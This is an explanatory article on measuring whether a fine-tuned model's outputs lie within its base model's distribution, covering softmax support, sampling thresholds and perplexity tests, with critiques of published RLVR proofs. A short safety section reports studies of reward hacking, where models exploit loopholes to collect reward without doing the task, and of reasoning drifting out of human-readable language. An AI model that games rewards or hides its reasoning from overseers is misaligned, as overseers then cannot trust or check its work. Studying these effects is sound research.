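# Measuring whether a fine-tuned model's outputs lie inside its base model's distribution

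## The question and the quantities used to answer it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and then train it further so that it follows instructions, solves problems or avoids certain behaviour. This later phase goes by the name of post-training or fine-tuning. The base model, written q, is the model before whichever training step is under study, and the tuned model, written π, is the same model after it. (Some studies start from a model that has already gone through some fine-tuning. "Base" then means only "before this step".)

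Fine-tuned models often succeed where their base models nearly always fail, and researchers disagree about why. Post-training may only increase the frequency of some outputs that the base model already produces occasionally, or it may lead to outputs that the base model would almost never have produced. Both explanations are claims about probabilities, so it helps to know how a model assigns a probability to text.

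### From next tokens to whole outputs

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

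To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, is therefore a product:

q(y | x) = q(y₁ | x) × q(y₂ | x, y₁) × q(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

with one factor for each token, including the end marker. Such products shrink fast. If the tokens of a thousand-token output have a probability of about 0.74 each, the whole output has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. No long output is probable in the everyday sense, and that includes the ones the model generates all day.

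Sampling directly from the softmax probabilities tends to produce strange text. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, each odd token is unlikely, but there are so many that one comes up fairly often. In an example from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture, pure sampling continues "The city of Paris is" with "accordion Tuesday gravel". One common adjustment, temperature, divides every score by a number τ before the softmax. In the toy example, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and τ = 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while τ = 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. Another common adjustment, top-p truncation (also called nucleus sampling), keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the others, and rescales the remaining probabilities.

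In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the study at the centre of the dispute, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. In the toy example, applying the temperature first changes the probabilities to 0.55, 0.33, 0.09 and 0.03. The first three words then total more than 0.95, so top-p removes the fourth, "that". The sampler can never choose this word, even though the network gives it a probability of one in twelve. "The base model's distribution" can therefore mean either the network's own probabilities or the distribution that the sampler draws from, and an output that is possible under the first may be impossible under the second.

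### Surprisal, perplexity and entropy

Surprisal is minus the natural logarithm of a probability, in units called nats. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and rarer tokens have more. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the surprisal of a whole output is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. Suppose a base model gives these probabilities to a five-token answer:

| Token | The | answer | is | 12 | (end) |
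|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Surprisal | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.105 | 2.996 | 0.105 |

The probabilities multiply to 0.0162, so this exact answer should turn up about once in 62 samples. The surprisals add up to 4.12 nats, or 0.82 per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here 2.28, which means the average surprisal is the same as if each token had been chosen from 2.28 equally likely options. The average doesn't show that nearly three quarters of the total surprisal comes from the token "12".

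Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens a model could produce next, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 0.90 to "14" at the fourth position and 0.05 each to "12" and "15", the entropy is 0.39 nats, and a "12", at 3.00 nats, is far more surprising than average. If the model instead gives 0.05 to each of twenty numbers, including "12", every number has a surprisal of 3.00 nats, and so the entropy is also 3.00 nats. Surprisal alone cannot distinguish these cases, because "12" has the same surprisal in both. For whole outputs, entropy is the average total surprisal of the model's own samples.

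### Three ways of training a model further

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the responses they want, and training raises the probability of each response, token by token. People usually write the responses, so the model learns from text it did not write. But Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that the same training objective works on human answers, solutions found by a search program, or samples that passed an automatic check. If the model generated those samples, supervised fine-tuning trains it on its own text.

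Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on responses from another, usually stronger, model called the teacher. For example, DeepSeek used reasoning generated by its model R1 to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All of the training text comes from outside the model being trained.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model only on text it wrote itself. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. In the basic form, the program checks only the final answer, not the reasoning that led to it. Training then raises the probability of the successful attempts and lowers that of the failed ones. Many versions add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In one set of experiments, Yue and colleagues drew eight attempts per problem, with 128 problems in each batch.

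Training can only reward attempts that the model makes. If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, and the model makes eight attempts each time the problem comes up, the problem will have to come up about 125,000 times on average before the first success, assuming the model stays the same. In practice, success on easier problems can change the odds of solving a hard one, because all of the model's outputs depend on the same parameters. Much of the disagreement is about how large this effect can be.

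### The dispute

One side holds that post-training, and RLVR in particular, reweights outputs the base model can already produce. Yue and colleagues and *Select and Improve* (2026) argue that RLVR makes successful ways of reasoning already present in the base model more frequent, and that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve.

On the other side of the debate, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning can teach a model behaviour to which its base model gave a negligible probability, but only if the reward gives accurate partial credit along the way. With a reward for complete success alone, the model does not discover such behaviour.

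The size of an improvement does not show whether a fine-tuned model's outputs lie inside its base model's distribution. Li and Liu analyze reward training with a penalty of strength β for departing from the base model. The ideal result multiplies the base model's probability for each output by e^(reward/β) and then rescales. If β = 0.1 and the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, each correct solution gains a factor of about 22,000 over each incorrect one, and the success rate rises from 0.1% to 96%. This gain comes entirely from reweighting outputs the base model could already produce, but a comparison of the two models on a single attempt would suggest that the tuned one had learned something new. However, the formula describes the ideal result, and a real training run reaches it only if it finds the rare correct solutions.

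Even with access to both models, it is hard to tell where a behaviour that appears after training came from. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) lists three possibilities: the base model may have lacked the behaviour, it may have had it at low probability, or its pretraining data may have contained it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer, because the same training can amplify an existing behaviour in one base model and create a new one in another.

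### Why it matters for safety

Developers test models for dangerous abilities and bad habits, and would like to run some of these tests on the base model before paying for a long post-training run. If post-training only changes how often the base model's existing behaviors appear, a large enough sample from the base model will contain, at some low rate, everything the tuned model later does often. But if post-training adds new behaviors, a clean result on the base model doesn't rule out problems in the tuned model.

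Tests of a base model's abilities give some indication of its abilities after fine-tuning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models at early stages of pretraining. In general, models that could solve more problems within a given number of attempts before reinforcement learning could also solve more afterwards.

Habits look harder to forecast. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task. Across 325 runs, they trained two small models on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded when at least half of a model's attempts first exploited the loophole. A model that cheated more at the outset sometimes took much longer to reach that point. The same starting model also reached it at very different times when they changed the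 order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem or the learning rate. They then fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model. It forecast the median onset for new training set-ups of the larger model with an error of 11%, against 24% for an estimate from five actual runs of each set-up, but it required data on how training unfolds as well as the starting rates. So even if the reweighting side is entirely right, testing a base model could reveal everything it might do after fine-tuning without showing which behaviour will take over.

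The other safety question is about language. Many reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble, which works only while the working stays readable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that supervised fine-tuning limits how far a model can drift from human language, because it pulls the model towards a fixed set of texts. RLVR with a reward for the answer alone sets no such limit. The proof is about how much drift training permits, which may be far more than it causes. The paper's definition of drift is also a little odd for this purpose, because it measures how much of what people would write the model has stopped producing. A model that always gave the same plain English answer would count as having drifted enormously, even though overseers could read it.

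Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on grade-school mathematics, with RLVR and with supervised fine-tuning. They then had other models guess each final answer from part of the working, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the RLVR working was harder to follow. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Qwen already knew the task, since about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop once it had answered. They conclude that drift sets in when the task is new to the base model. Three models and one dataset are weak evidence for this, but if it holds, working becomes hard to read in exactly the cases where post-training adds the most.

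### What "inside the distribution" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "inside its base model's distribution". For example, a tuned model might write a thousand-token solution whose total surprisal under the base model is 400 nats, while the base model's own attempts at the same problem usually total between 280 and 320.

Li and Liu reject the test of whether the base model could produce the solution at all as too weak to be useful. The solution passes, with a probability of e⁻⁴⁰⁰, but so would a thousand tokens of gibberish, because softmax gives every token some probability.

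The solution's total probability under the base model is negligible, but so is that of the base model's own attempts. The solution is still about 10⁴³ times less probable than an ordinary attempt, because their total log-probabilities differ by 100 nats. Per-token averages make this difference look small. The average negative log-probability per token is 0.4 nats for the solution and about 0.3 for the base model's attempts, which correspond to perplexities of 1.49 and 1.35.

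It isn't typical either, since 400 is well outside the usual range. An output can also fall below that range. A text that repeated one sentence over and over might total only 100 nats, which would make it far more probable than any normal attempt but still nothing like what the base model usually writes.

A looser standard is that the base model can produce the output in a feasible number of samples, at least if only the answer has to match and not the exact wording. Suppose that one base-model attempt in 500 reaches the same correct answer. A thousand attempts will then find it with a probability of 86%. Whether an output meets this standard therefore depends on how many attempts are feasible and on the sampler's settings. Li and Liu stress this, as does Qu, who calls the standard "effective full-solution support".

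The base model may also be able to carry out each step of the solution reliably as a separate task, yet never combine the steps. Qu calls this "atomic primitive coverage". Measuring it involves testing the base model on a set of smaller tasks, not calculating the probability of the solution itself.

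## Support: whether the base model could produce the output at all

The weakest of these standards is a probability above zero. For a prompt x, the support of the base model is the set of all outputs y with q(y | x) > 0. An answer belongs to the support if at least one output in that set ends with that answer. This definition is called strict support. A variant called empirical support replaces zero with a small positive threshold.

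### Why strict support excludes nothing

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because e to any finite power is positive. A token whose score is 50 points below the top one can still have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². A product of positive factors is also positive, so every finite string of tokens that finishes with the end marker lies in the support of every softmax language model, whatever the prompt. The base model and the tuned model have exactly the same support, and no amount of training can change that. (Computer arithmetic sometimes rounds a tiny probability down to zero, but this comes from the number format and not from anything the model has learned.)

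Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* gives another reason why stray tokens keep some probability in practice. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the internal state from which the model computes their scores has only thousands of dimensions. The model cannot give each token its own direction, so some interference is inevitable. Even when "owl" is the obvious next word, unrelated tokens keep small probabilities.

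### How truncated sampling creates real zeros

Top-p truncation does rule outputs out, but which ones depends on the sampling settings, even when the network is the same. In the four-word example from the previous section, temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 excluded "that". At temperature 1 all four words are possible, and at 0.1 only "all" is. Raising top-p to 0.98 at temperature 0.6 also makes "that" possible again.

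A length limit also gives any longer output a probability of zero. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and stopped every response at 32,768 tokens.

Truncation makes support a very strict test for long outputs, because a single excluded token reduces the probability of the whole output to zero. Suppose that 1% of the tokens a base model samples without truncation are ones that top-p would have removed. A thousand-token output then has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, of containing no such tokens. Nearly every output of that length would have zero probability under top-p, even though the same model wrote it. A tuned model's output having zero probability under a truncated base model is therefore very weak evidence that training added anything.

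### The argument that RLVR cannot leave the support

In an appendix to the February 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues used support to argue that RLVR stays within the limits of its base model. An earlier, related workshop abstract, *On the Limits of RLVR*, announced a proof that RLVR "predominantly preserves" the base model's support.

The argument begins with an output that has zero probability under the base model. RLVR trains only on the model's own attempts, and the model never produces this output, so it earns no reward and contributes nothing to the update. Its probability is still zero after the first update, and the same reasoning applies to every later one. A reader on the discussion page for *The Invisible Leash* (2025) asked why an output that contributes nothing to the update must stay at zero. An author replied that the update raises an output's probability only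 if the output receives a training signal, and an output with zero probability receives none.

A softmax network gives every output a nonzero probability, so the theorem, which concerns outputs with zero probability, is only vacuously true of it. The argument would hold for a model that stored a separate probability for each output, with some exactly zero. To matter for the dispute, it would also have to hold for outputs whose probability is merely tiny, but in a softmax network such an output can gain probability even if it is never sampled.

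Even at a single position in the text, a training update can raise the probability of tokens the model didn't sample. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model samples the first in an attempt that fails. The standard update lowers the score of the sampled token and raises the scores of the others in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11.

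Most of the gain went to the token that was already likely. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) finds that this happens generally: when training penalises a token, the freed probability goes disproportionately to the most likely alternatives. Rewarding successful attempts also widens the gap between the top candidate and the rest. This gives some support to Wu and colleagues' view that RLVR concentrates on what the base model already favours, but a tendency doesn't establish the impossibility in their theorem.

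A larger gap in the proof is that it ignores shared weights. All outputs depend on the same parameters, so an update made for one also changes the others. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) collect cases where narrow training had wide effects. In one, by Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned to behave in a particular way could afterwards describe that behaviour, although the training data contained no such descriptions. The fine-tuning was supervised, however, and the models may have been able to produce the descriptions fairly often before it.

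Qu gives a more direct case, in which the model's success rate was measured before reinforcement learning. A version of the small model Gemma-3-1B had learned two operations on strings of digits separately, but not how to combine them. It failed all 9,600 attempts at 150 test problems that required combinations (64 attempts at each), so its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.03%. After reinforcement learning on other problems of the same kind, 48% of its attempts at the test problems succeeded, averaged over three runs. Qu found the likely explanation in the training logs. Before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Two Qwen models with the same preparation also had no successes on the test problems beforehand, and they did not improve. So a model seems to need some successes during training, but not on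 the problems on which it later improves.

Even zeros that come from truncation can disappear during training. At temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, the word "that" in the toy example is impossible, with a score of −0.5. If updates made for other reasons raised its score to −0.2, the combined probability of the first three words would fall just below 0.95, and "that" would become possible again.

There is one setting in which a limit of this kind does bind. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) considers methods that draw a fixed store of attempts from the starting model and can do nothing except assign weights to them. Suppose the store contains no output from some useful set A. The method then falls short of the best achievable result by at least

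β × ln(1 / (1 − P(A))),

where β is the penalty strength, as before, and P(A) is the probability that the ideal reweighted distribution gives to A. The result here means the expected reward minus the penalty. In the previous section's example, β was 0.1 and ideal reweighting raised the success rate from 0.1% to 96%. If the store holds no correct solution, the shortfall is about 0.31, which is practically everything that training could have gained.

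If the store contains no correct solution, a larger store can help, but more passes over the same one will not. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a store of 8 attempts has a 99% chance of containing no correct solution, and with 3,000 attempts the chance falls to 5%. The theorem does not apply to ordinary RLVR, which keeps drawing new attempts from the model as it changes. It does not strictly cover a neural network trained on the store either, because training also changes the network's probabilities for outputs outside the store.

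### What happens in the limit of many attempts

From the preservation of support, Wu and colleagues derived a corollary about pass@k: as the number of attempts k grows without limit, the tuned model's chance of solving a problem cannot exceed the base model's. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

and this tends to 1 whenever p is above zero. Without truncation, p is above zero for both models on any problem that has a correct output, so the corollary compares 1 with 1. It has no bearing on any number of attempts that someone could actually make. If p is one in a billion for the base model and one in two for the tuned model, the base model needs about three billion attempts for a 95% chance of success and the tuned model needs five, yet the two limits are equal. With truncation, p can be exactly zero for the base model. But then the corollary may be false,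 because the tuned model's sampler may keep a token that the base model's sampler removed.

In the same appendix, Wu and colleagues also argued that with many attempts the tuned model will typically do worse than its base model. They suggested that ideal reweighting, as given by the previous section's formula, could make rare correct solutions less likely. It cannot, because with a reward of 1 or 0 the formula multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, which is never below one. Their October 2026 revision proves that pass@k does not fall for any k under ideal reweighting. Real tuned models do fail on some problems that their base models solved, and in Wu and colleagues' experiments these losses outnumber the gains. The cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as truncated sampling or the way training on one problem changes the answers to another.

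The formula's derivation covers only distributions that give zero probability wherever the base model does. Because the derivation assumes the limit on support, the formula is not independent evidence for that limit either.

### Whether reweighting always lowers entropy

Another theorem in the February appendix stated that reweighting by reward always reduces entropy unless every output has the same reward. If this were true, a tuned model's outputs would have to be less varied than its base model's.

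Reweighting a base model's outputs can raise entropy as well as lower it. Suppose a model has two possible outputs and gives probability 0.9 to the wrong one and 0.1 to the correct one. Multiplying the correct output's weight by nine makes the two weights equal, so each output has a probability of 0.5 after rescaling, and entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. Applying the same factor again gives the wrong output 0.1 and the correct one 0.9, and entropy falls back to 0.33 nats.

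The proof uses the wrong average in its equation for the KL divergence from the tuned model to the base model, which measures how far apart they are. This divergence equals the average surprisal of the tuned model's outputs under the base model, minus the tuned model's entropy. The proof replaces the first term with the base model's own entropy. In the example, the average surprisal is 1.20 nats, but the base model's entropy is only 0.33. The divergence is 0.51 nats, so the proof's equation gives the tuned model an entropy of −0.19 nats, and entropy cannot be negative.

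The October revision itself gives the two-output example and no longer claims that entropy must fall. Part of the claim still holds up well as an observation about current training. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question from nine models and found that the entropy of the final answers fell after RLVR in every comparison. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the RLVR method DAPO, it fell from 1.61 to 0.61 nats. The same model's average entropy per token rose from 0.18 to 0.29 nats, which means its wording became less predictable even though its final answers varied less.

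### Empirical support: a threshold in place of zero

A threshold of zero does not distinguish between outputs, so the obvious fix is to raise it. Empirical support at threshold ε is the set of outputs or answers with a probability above ε. For reasoning problems, it is more useful to add up the probabilities of all outputs that reach a correct answer and compare the total with ε.

The threshold comes from the number of samples. Suppose that n independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

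ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Attempts per problem, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

Wu and colleagues made 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem for some models and 256 for another, so their test for "outside the support" was about thirty times stricter for the first group. A base-model success rate of one in 200 is below the threshold for 256 attempts but far above the threshold for 8,192.

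Results on automatically generated dice problems show how much the number of attempts matters. The tuned model was ProRL, and its base model was a small distilled model. With four attempts per problem, ProRL solved 82% of the problems and the base model solved none, so all of ProRL's successes looked new. The base model solved 48% of the problems with 1,024 attempts and all of them with 8,192, so by that last standard none of ProRL's successes were new.

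A fixed budget doesn't give a sharp boundary either. If the base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, 8,192 attempts will find a solution about 8% of the time. Of a thousand such problems, around 80 will appear to be inside the support, and a second run will give a mostly different 80. The automatic checker's mistakes also add up. If it accepts a wrong answer once in 10,000 attempts, 8,192 attempts will produce at least one false success 56% of the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

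According to a theorem about empirical support, also in the February appendix, an output whose probability is below the threshold ε under the base model stays below it after RLVR. In the proof, when training penalises failed attempts, each update can multiply the probability of an unsampled token by at most e^(2η), where η is the step size. Over K updates, the probability of a T-token output can grow by a factor of at most e^(2ηTK). Wu and colleagues then reasoned that as ε goes to zero, ε times any finite factor does too.

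But the number of samples fixes ε, so ε doesn't go to zero, and the factor grows exponentially with the number of training steps times the response length. One of their training runs lasted 300 steps, and its starting model wrote 10,422 tokens per response on average. With η = 10⁻⁶, the factor is about 520, which raises the ceiling on an output's probability from 0.037% to 19%. With η = 10⁻⁵, the factor is about 10²⁷, and the ceiling is so far above 100% that it doesn't limit the probability. (These values of η are only illustrations, because the proof's step size applies to the tokens' scores and isn't directly comparable to a learning rate for the network's parameters.) The proof therefore doesn't rule out that training multiplies the probability of rare outputs by such amounts, though a loose upper bound doesn't show that it does.

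The theorem is also about exact token sequences, while the experiments count correct answers. If a 10,000-token response has an average surprisal of 0.44 nats per token, the average entropy Wu and colleagues measured for the same starting model, its probability is about 10⁻¹⁹⁰⁰. No single response of that length is above any usable threshold under either model, so for long responses the theorem compares two empty sets. A bound on answers has to allow for the longest response that reaches the answer. At the limit of 32,768 tokens, 300 updates with η = 10⁻⁶ allow the answer's probability to change by a factor of about 350 million.

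Pure reweighting can bring new problems into the empirical support, a point conceded in the October revision. For example, the base model might solve a problem once in 100,000 attempts, well below the threshold for 8,192 samples. The ideal reweighting from the previous section, with β = 0.1, multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000 and raises the success rate to 18%. The problem has now crossed the threshold, although the relative probabilities of its correct solutions are unchanged. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't show whether RLVR created a solution or amplified one that was too rare for the test to find.

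## The average likelihood per token

Sampling a base model thousands of times to see whether it reaches an answer takes a lot of compute. Scoring an existing text takes a single pass, and perplexity summarizes the result in one number, which is lower for more predictable text. If a tuned model's output has a low perplexity under the base model, that does not necessarily mean the base model could easily have written it.

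### The original test

Yue and colleagues picked two problems at random from AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. They generated 16 responses to each problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and 16 more with a version of the same model after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on other mathematics problems. They also generated eight per problem with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from a different developer. They then used the base model to score the responses.

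The perplexities of the tuned model's responses closely matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, which means the base model could predict the tuned model's text about as well, per token, as its own most predictable responses. Yue and colleagues took this to suggest that the tuned model's responses were "highly likely to be generated by the base model". In summing up their analysis, they made the stronger claim that all the reasoning paths the tuned model uses are already present in the base model's sampling distribution.

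Two problems are weak evidence for such a general statement. Even on a single problem, if one in twenty of the tuned model's responses used a new method, a sample of 16 would miss it 44% of the time. AIME24 was also an unlikely place to find anything new, because the base model, given enough attempts, solved every AIME24 problem that the tuned model solved.

The o1 responses provide a comparison from outside the model family, but they can't show whether the test detects abilities the base model lacks. High perplexity on them would show that perplexity rises with another model's way of writing. Testing whether it also rises with missing abilities would require solutions, written in the base model's own style, to problems that the base model practically never solves.

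### Rare successes with ordinary averages

Suppose a task requires 20 decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). If the tuned model always gets them right, tuning has raised the success rate from almost zero to 100%.

Each correct decision has a surprisal of 0.69 nats under the base model, so the 20 decisions total 13.9 nats. If the solution is 2,000 tokens long, they add only 0.007 nats per token. If everything else contributes an average of 0.3 nats per token, the 20 decisions raise the perplexity from 1.350 to 1.359.

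A comparison with the base model's own responses would show even less than this tiny difference. If each decision has just one wrong option, that option also has a probability of one half and a surprisal of 0.69 nats. The base model's failed attempts therefore have the same total surprisal as the perfect solution, 13.9 nats, and the same perplexity. The perfect solution is rare because only one of about a million possible combinations gets every decision right. Perplexity is calculated for one text at a time, so it doesn't reflect the number of alternatives.

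The average changes only slightly when the correct decisions are less likely. If the base model makes each decision correctly one time in ten, it gets all 20 right once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is too rare to find by sampling. The correct decisions then have a total surprisal of 46 nats, or 0.023 per token, and the perplexity is 1.38. The perplexity of a base model's attempts at the same problem can easily vary by as much as this change.

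### Wordy text and low-temperature text

In online discussions of the test, people also objected that wordier text has a lower average. For example, a reasoning model might repeat parts of the question word for word, and copied text is very easy to predict.

A 500-token solution with an average surprisal of 0.4 nats has a total surprisal of 200 nats and a perplexity of 1.49. Adding 500 tokens of copied text at 0.01 nats each raises the total to 205 nats, which makes the response about 150 times less probable. But the average falls to 0.205 nats and the perplexity to 1.23, so by these measures the response looks more like something the base model would write, even though the solution hasn't changed.

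RLVR can greatly lengthen or shorten a model's responses. On mathematics benchmarks, Wu and colleagues found that the average response from a 32-billion-parameter model grew from 1,426 tokens to 4,989 after training with DAPO, while the average from ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter base model fell from 10,422 to 6,479 after training. Longer responses may therefore explain some low perplexities, but tuning doesn't always make responses longer.

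The sampling temperature also affects the score, even when the length stays the same. In the four-word example "So long and thanks for" (with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08), a lower temperature favours the likelier words. Those words have a lower surprisal under the original probabilities, so the average falls:

| How the sampler chooses | Average surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
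| Temperature 1 | 1.21 | 3.36 |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 1.02 | 2.76 |
| Always the likeliest word (greedy) | 0.81 | 2.26 |

The same network produces and scores the text in all three rows. Greedy text has the lowest perplexity because every token is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

However, a model sampling at temperature 1 would almost never write the greedy text. If a thousand positions in a row had these same four probabilities, the greedy text would have a total surprisal of 814 nats and an ordinary sample would have about 1,212. The greedy text would be about 10¹⁷³ times more probable than any one ordinary sample, but its own probability would still be only about 10⁻³⁵³. Sampling usually produces ordinary texts because there are so many of them, even though each one is very improbable. A text can therefore have a much lower perplexity than everything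 the base model normally writes and still almost never appear.

This matters for Yue and colleagues' test because RLVR often concentrates a model's choices, much as a lower temperature does. On AMC23, another set of competition problems, they measured an output entropy at temperature 0.6 of about 0.47 for the base model and 0.22 for a tuned version. They had to raise the tuned model's temperature to 0.9 to match the base model's entropy. They made this adjustment to compare success rates, but it would be just as useful for comparing perplexities. Another simple control would be to score greedy text from the base model. If that text scored as low as the tuned model's responses, the low scores would be very weak evidence of how often the base model produces such responses.

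### The same average on more problems

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, used perplexity on a much larger scale. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with RLVR for 500 steps and sampled 16 responses per problem across four mathematics benchmarks. As training went on, the perplexity of the tuned model's responses under the base model fell, while the perplexity of the base model's original responses under the tuned model rose, even for correct responses. They conclude that RLVR concentrates probability on the outputs that were already most likely under the base model, whether or not they are correct.

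Using whole benchmarks removes the worry that two problems may be unrepresentative, and a trend over hundreds of training steps is more convincing than a single measurement. But the scores are still averages per token, and they depend on length and on how concentrated the model's choices are.

Lowering the temperature would produce both trends without any training. In the four-word example, going from temperature 1 to 0.6, without top-p, lowers the samples' average surprisal under the original network from 1.21 to 1.06 nats. Scoring the original samples at temperature 0.6 instead raises their average from 1.21 to 1.27. The results are therefore good evidence that training sharpened the model, but they don't rule out other changes, because 20 decisions that training made reliable would hardly affect either average in a long solution.

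Nguyen and colleagues average the perplexities themselves, which gives a few odd responses a lot of weight. Fifteen responses with a perplexity of 1.2 and one garbled response with a perplexity of 10 have a mean of 1.75. If training only stopped the occasional garbled response, the mean would fall to 1.2. The base model solved some problems by writing Python code, but training moved it almost entirely to ordinary prose. If code and prose differ in perplexity, this change would also shift the average, even if the model still wrote each of them exactly as before.

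They made better use of perplexity when they compared the problems on which accuracy rose most during training with those on which it fell most. Correct solutions to the problems where accuracy rose had lower perplexity under the base model, so perplexity gave some indication of where RLVR would help. But low perplexity may simply indicate easier problems, which tend to have conventional solutions that the base model already finds fairly often.

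### High perplexity as a sign of novelty

*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) relies on the idea that if low perplexity means an output is familiar, high perplexity should mean it is new. Its method changes the penalty for departing from the starting model so that training suppresses unlikely text less strongly. The paper tests three versions: one varies the penalty at random, one favours surprising tokens, and one favours points in the text where the model is uncertain what to write next.

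To see whether the method led to new ways of reasoning, Lee and colleagues chose two AIME geometry problems, because geometry allows many approaches. They sampled 64 responses each from the starting model, the model trained with ordinary RLVR, and the models trained with the three versions of their method. They then measured the perplexity of every response under the starting model. The three versions produced more responses with unusually high perplexity than ordinary RLVR did, and they took this as a sign that the method preserves rare ways of reasoning.

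The larger sample helps, because a method that appears in one response in twenty would be missing from all 64 only 4% of the time. It also makes sense to look at the most unusual responses separately, since an average over all responses could hide them. But the sample still covers only two problems, and this time the researchers chose them deliberately.

The bigger difficulty is that high perplexity has many causes, including odd phrasing and plain nonsense. Lee and colleagues themselves say that surprisal mostly reflects rare wording, such as uncommon numerical expressions, rather than differences in reasoning. The version of their method that favours surprising tokens should therefore produce more high-perplexity responses even if the reasoning stays the same. That version also averaged 25.2% accuracy on a single attempt across three benchmarks, against 26.6% for ordinary RLVR, so the unusual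 responses didn't reliably improve results.

As a more direct test of the idea, they also searched correct solutions for keywords that indicate a proof by contradiction. The average frequency was 3.3% for the version that favours uncertain points and 0.8% after ordinary RLVR. The starting model already used such proofs 0.7% of the time, so training seems to have made a rare strategy more common rather than introduced a new one.

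### Scoring text from other models

Wu and colleagues took reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its perplexity under ProRL and under ProRL's base model. In most cases it was higher under ProRL. For AIME24 problems that only the base model could solve, the perplexity of Claude's reasoning was 1.70 under the base model and 2.12 under ProRL. For problems that neither model could solve, it was 8.76 and 14.91, respectively. Wu and colleagues conclude that RLVR narrowed the range of reasoning to which the model gives a reasonable probability.

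This set-up avoids two of the earlier problems. Both models score the same text, so a wordy solution can't favour one of them by being longer. Neither model wrote the text, so their sampling temperatures don't matter. But the result measures how well ProRL predicts other models' writing, not whether ProRL's own writing lies inside its base model's distribution. A tuned model could get worse at predicting Claude's text whether it writes only things its base model often writes or has learned something new.

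The style of the text is especially important with these models. ProRL's base model is a distillation of DeepSeek-R1, so its developers had trained it to imitate one of the two sources of the text. Almost any further training on something else could make R1's text less predictable to the model. Wu and colleagues accept that format differences play a part, but they think the narrowing is the main cause.

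The pattern reversed for the few problems that only ProRL could solve. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, R1's reasoning had a perplexity of 1.41 under the base model and 1.28 under ProRL. Wu and colleagues call the improvement modest and infer that ProRL's new solutions came from unlikely parts of the base model's distribution and did not involve new structures of reasoning.

Over 2,000 tokens, however, the gap between 1.41 and 1.28 comes to 193 nats, which would make the text about 10⁸⁴ times more probable under ProRL than under its base model. The inference also rests on fewer than ten problems, and it uses scores for solutions that R1 wrote to draw a conclusion about solutions that ProRL wrote.

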